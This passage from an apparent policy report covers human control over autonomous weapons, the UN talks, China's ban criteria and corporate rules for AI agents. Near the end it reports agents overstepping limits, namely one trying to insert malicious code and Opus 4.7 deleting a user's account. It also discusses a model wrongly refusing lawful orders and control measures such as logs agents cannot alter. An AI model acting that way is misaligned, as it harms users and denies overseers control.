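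There is still a reason to require by law that people take part in decisions about nuclear use, since a president can withdraw a policy with a signature but can't repeal a law that way. Trump's June memorandum cancelled a 2024 national security memorandum "and associated guidance", and that guidance had barred agencies from taking people out of these decisions.

The ban covers only the decision to launch. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the computer had no power to launch anything, and the danger was that people would believe its false report. A modern AI system could give a president the same false report in more convincing detail, and the president would have only minutes to consider it. The ban would not apply because a person would formally make the decision. Gillibrand's bill would also bar the use of AI in choosing targets for nuclear weapons. It would still allow AI to analyse the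 warnings, where it could do both the most good and the most harm.

The draft doesn't address conventional forces that provoke each other. Rivals would probably have to agree on a rule for this together. A possible model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies promised not to harass each other's ships and aircraft, for example by simulating attacks. The two navies also met regularly to discuss problems. A similar agreement could set a minimum distance between autonomous boats and foreign warships, and each side could monitor the other's compliance without inspecting any software.

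### Meaningful human control as a legal standard

Many governments and campaigners want "meaningful human control", a stricter standard than appropriate human judgment. It requires a person to understand each use of force and be able to direct it effectively.

The difference matters most when someone formally approves an attack without being able to judge it. In the Minab case, an officer who saw only the wrong label could still have refused, but it is hard to call this meaningful control. Of the standards governments have discussed, this one addresses the problem most directly.

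Allies of the United States describe the human role in different terms, several of which are compared by The Cove, a professional education site run by the Australian Army. British policy requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for appropriate levels of judgment and care, with clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 countries, not including Australia, called for meaningful human control in a joint statement to the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons.

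The United Kingdom also uses the stricter phrase, "meaningful human control", in its wider doctrine, but says it will achieve this through "context-appropriate human involvement". This brings back "appropriate", the flexible word that the stricter standard was meant to replace. A treaty that required meaningful human control without defining it could let every country keep its present practice.

A useful definition would state what a person must know and be able to do. It could require, for example, that whoever approves an attack can see when the information about the target was last checked and has enough time to ask for another check. This would be practical for a building on a list of fixed targets but impossible for each of 60 drones flying at a ship, so the treaty would need separate rules for defence against fast attacks.

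### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that produced restrictions on land mines and a ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In September 2026 the convention's expert group was considering a text on whether people can predict and control what an autonomous weapon does. Predictability and control are better tests than autonomy alone, because even a sophisticated missile interceptor may be quite predictable if it operates for a few seconds over empty sea. Both tests also apply to a weapon that works as designed, so they would cover some attacks that are not runaway behaviour.

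China has proposed a much narrower ban. In a 2022 working paper for the talks, it listed five basic characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon:

- The weapon is lethal.
- No person intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets.
- It learns by itself and develops beyond what people expected.

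The third and fifth of these come close to describing runaway AI. But the paper presents the five as a set, so a weapon with only four could fall outside the ban. A manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding an off switch, even one that no operator could use before the weapon fired. The Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia would also fall outside it, because people chose where to send them and the drones are not known to learn in flight.

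A weapon with all five characteristics would be as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy, so few armies would want one. China can therefore support a ban without giving up much. The criteria would be more useful if any one of them were enough to ban a weapon. A rule against weapons that nobody can terminate, for example, would force designers to add a time limit or a way to abort. A rule against weapons that develop beyond expectations would match the ICRC's objection to weapons that change after an attack has begun.

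In November 2026 the convention's members met in Geneva for a review conference. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) collects two accounts of how it ended. Nearly 100 countries wanted to negotiate a binding ban on weapons that can kill without a person giving the final order to fire. The United States was among the countries that opposed a mandate for those negotiations. After talks into the early hours of 21 November, the conference agreed to draw up an instrument by 2028, without deciding that it would be binding.

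Russia has long argued that the existing laws of war are enough and has opposed a new treaty. The United States similarly prefers national policies and voluntary commitments, such as the 2023 declaration, to a new treaty. Both countries are building autonomous weapons, so they would have to give up more under a treaty than most of its supporters would.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the outcome disappointing and the lowest common denominator. Switzerland's foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward. The Swiss have a point, because under the previous mandate the experts had only to formulate elements of an instrument, and they now have to draft the instrument itself. But the campaigners also have reason to be disappointed. Any country that dislikes the draft in 2028 can still block it, and a text that Russia and the United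 States both accept may contain few rules that their armed forces don't already follow.

Countries that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the convention, as supporters of the bans on land mines and cluster munitions did when the convention's members could not agree. Those treaties set much stronger rules, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either one. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out the countries with the most advanced programmes, at least at first. It could still influence them if it made such weapons harder to export or to base on an ally's territory.

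Even a strong treaty under this convention would cover only weapons. An AI agent that redirected a convoy or broke into a hospital's network would be outside its scope.

### Rules that companies set for their own models

Companies have gone further than governments in writing rules for agents. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it develops. THE Journal reported that month that the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

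Microsoft's draft rule addresses the main cause of the agent incidents of 2026. Under it, the agent that tried to insert malicious code into a real project should have reported that it could not complete the exercise. The rule is also stricter than requiring an off switch, because the model must stop at the boundary before anyone has noticed a problem.

Writing the rule is much easier than getting a model to follow it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is supposed to guide development from 2027. In Anthropic's experiments, a reminder to leave other systems alone lost much of its effect after a few more turns. Training on tasks where the model should give up appears to help.

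The rule might also cause problems for a military customer, because a model trained to fail rather than break a rule could refuse an order that it had wrongly been trained to treat as forbidden. The Pentagon said it feared this kind of failure from Claude. For most tasks, a refusal does less harm than an unauthorised attack. But if a system that protects a ship from missiles refused an order, the crew could die, so the same rule would not suit every role.

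In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop one in the middle of a task, according to The Next Web. This approach doesn't depend on the model obeying instructions. An organisation following it would give an agent only the permissions it needed for the job, keep records that the agent could not alter, and require a second approval for anything irreversible.

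The US military already bars anyone from working alone with a nuclear weapon, however trustworthy they seem. Extending the same caution to AI agents would have limited the damage in several of the 2026 incidents, including Opus 4.7's deletion of a user's account. It would help less with a targeting system like Maven, which could not attack anything.
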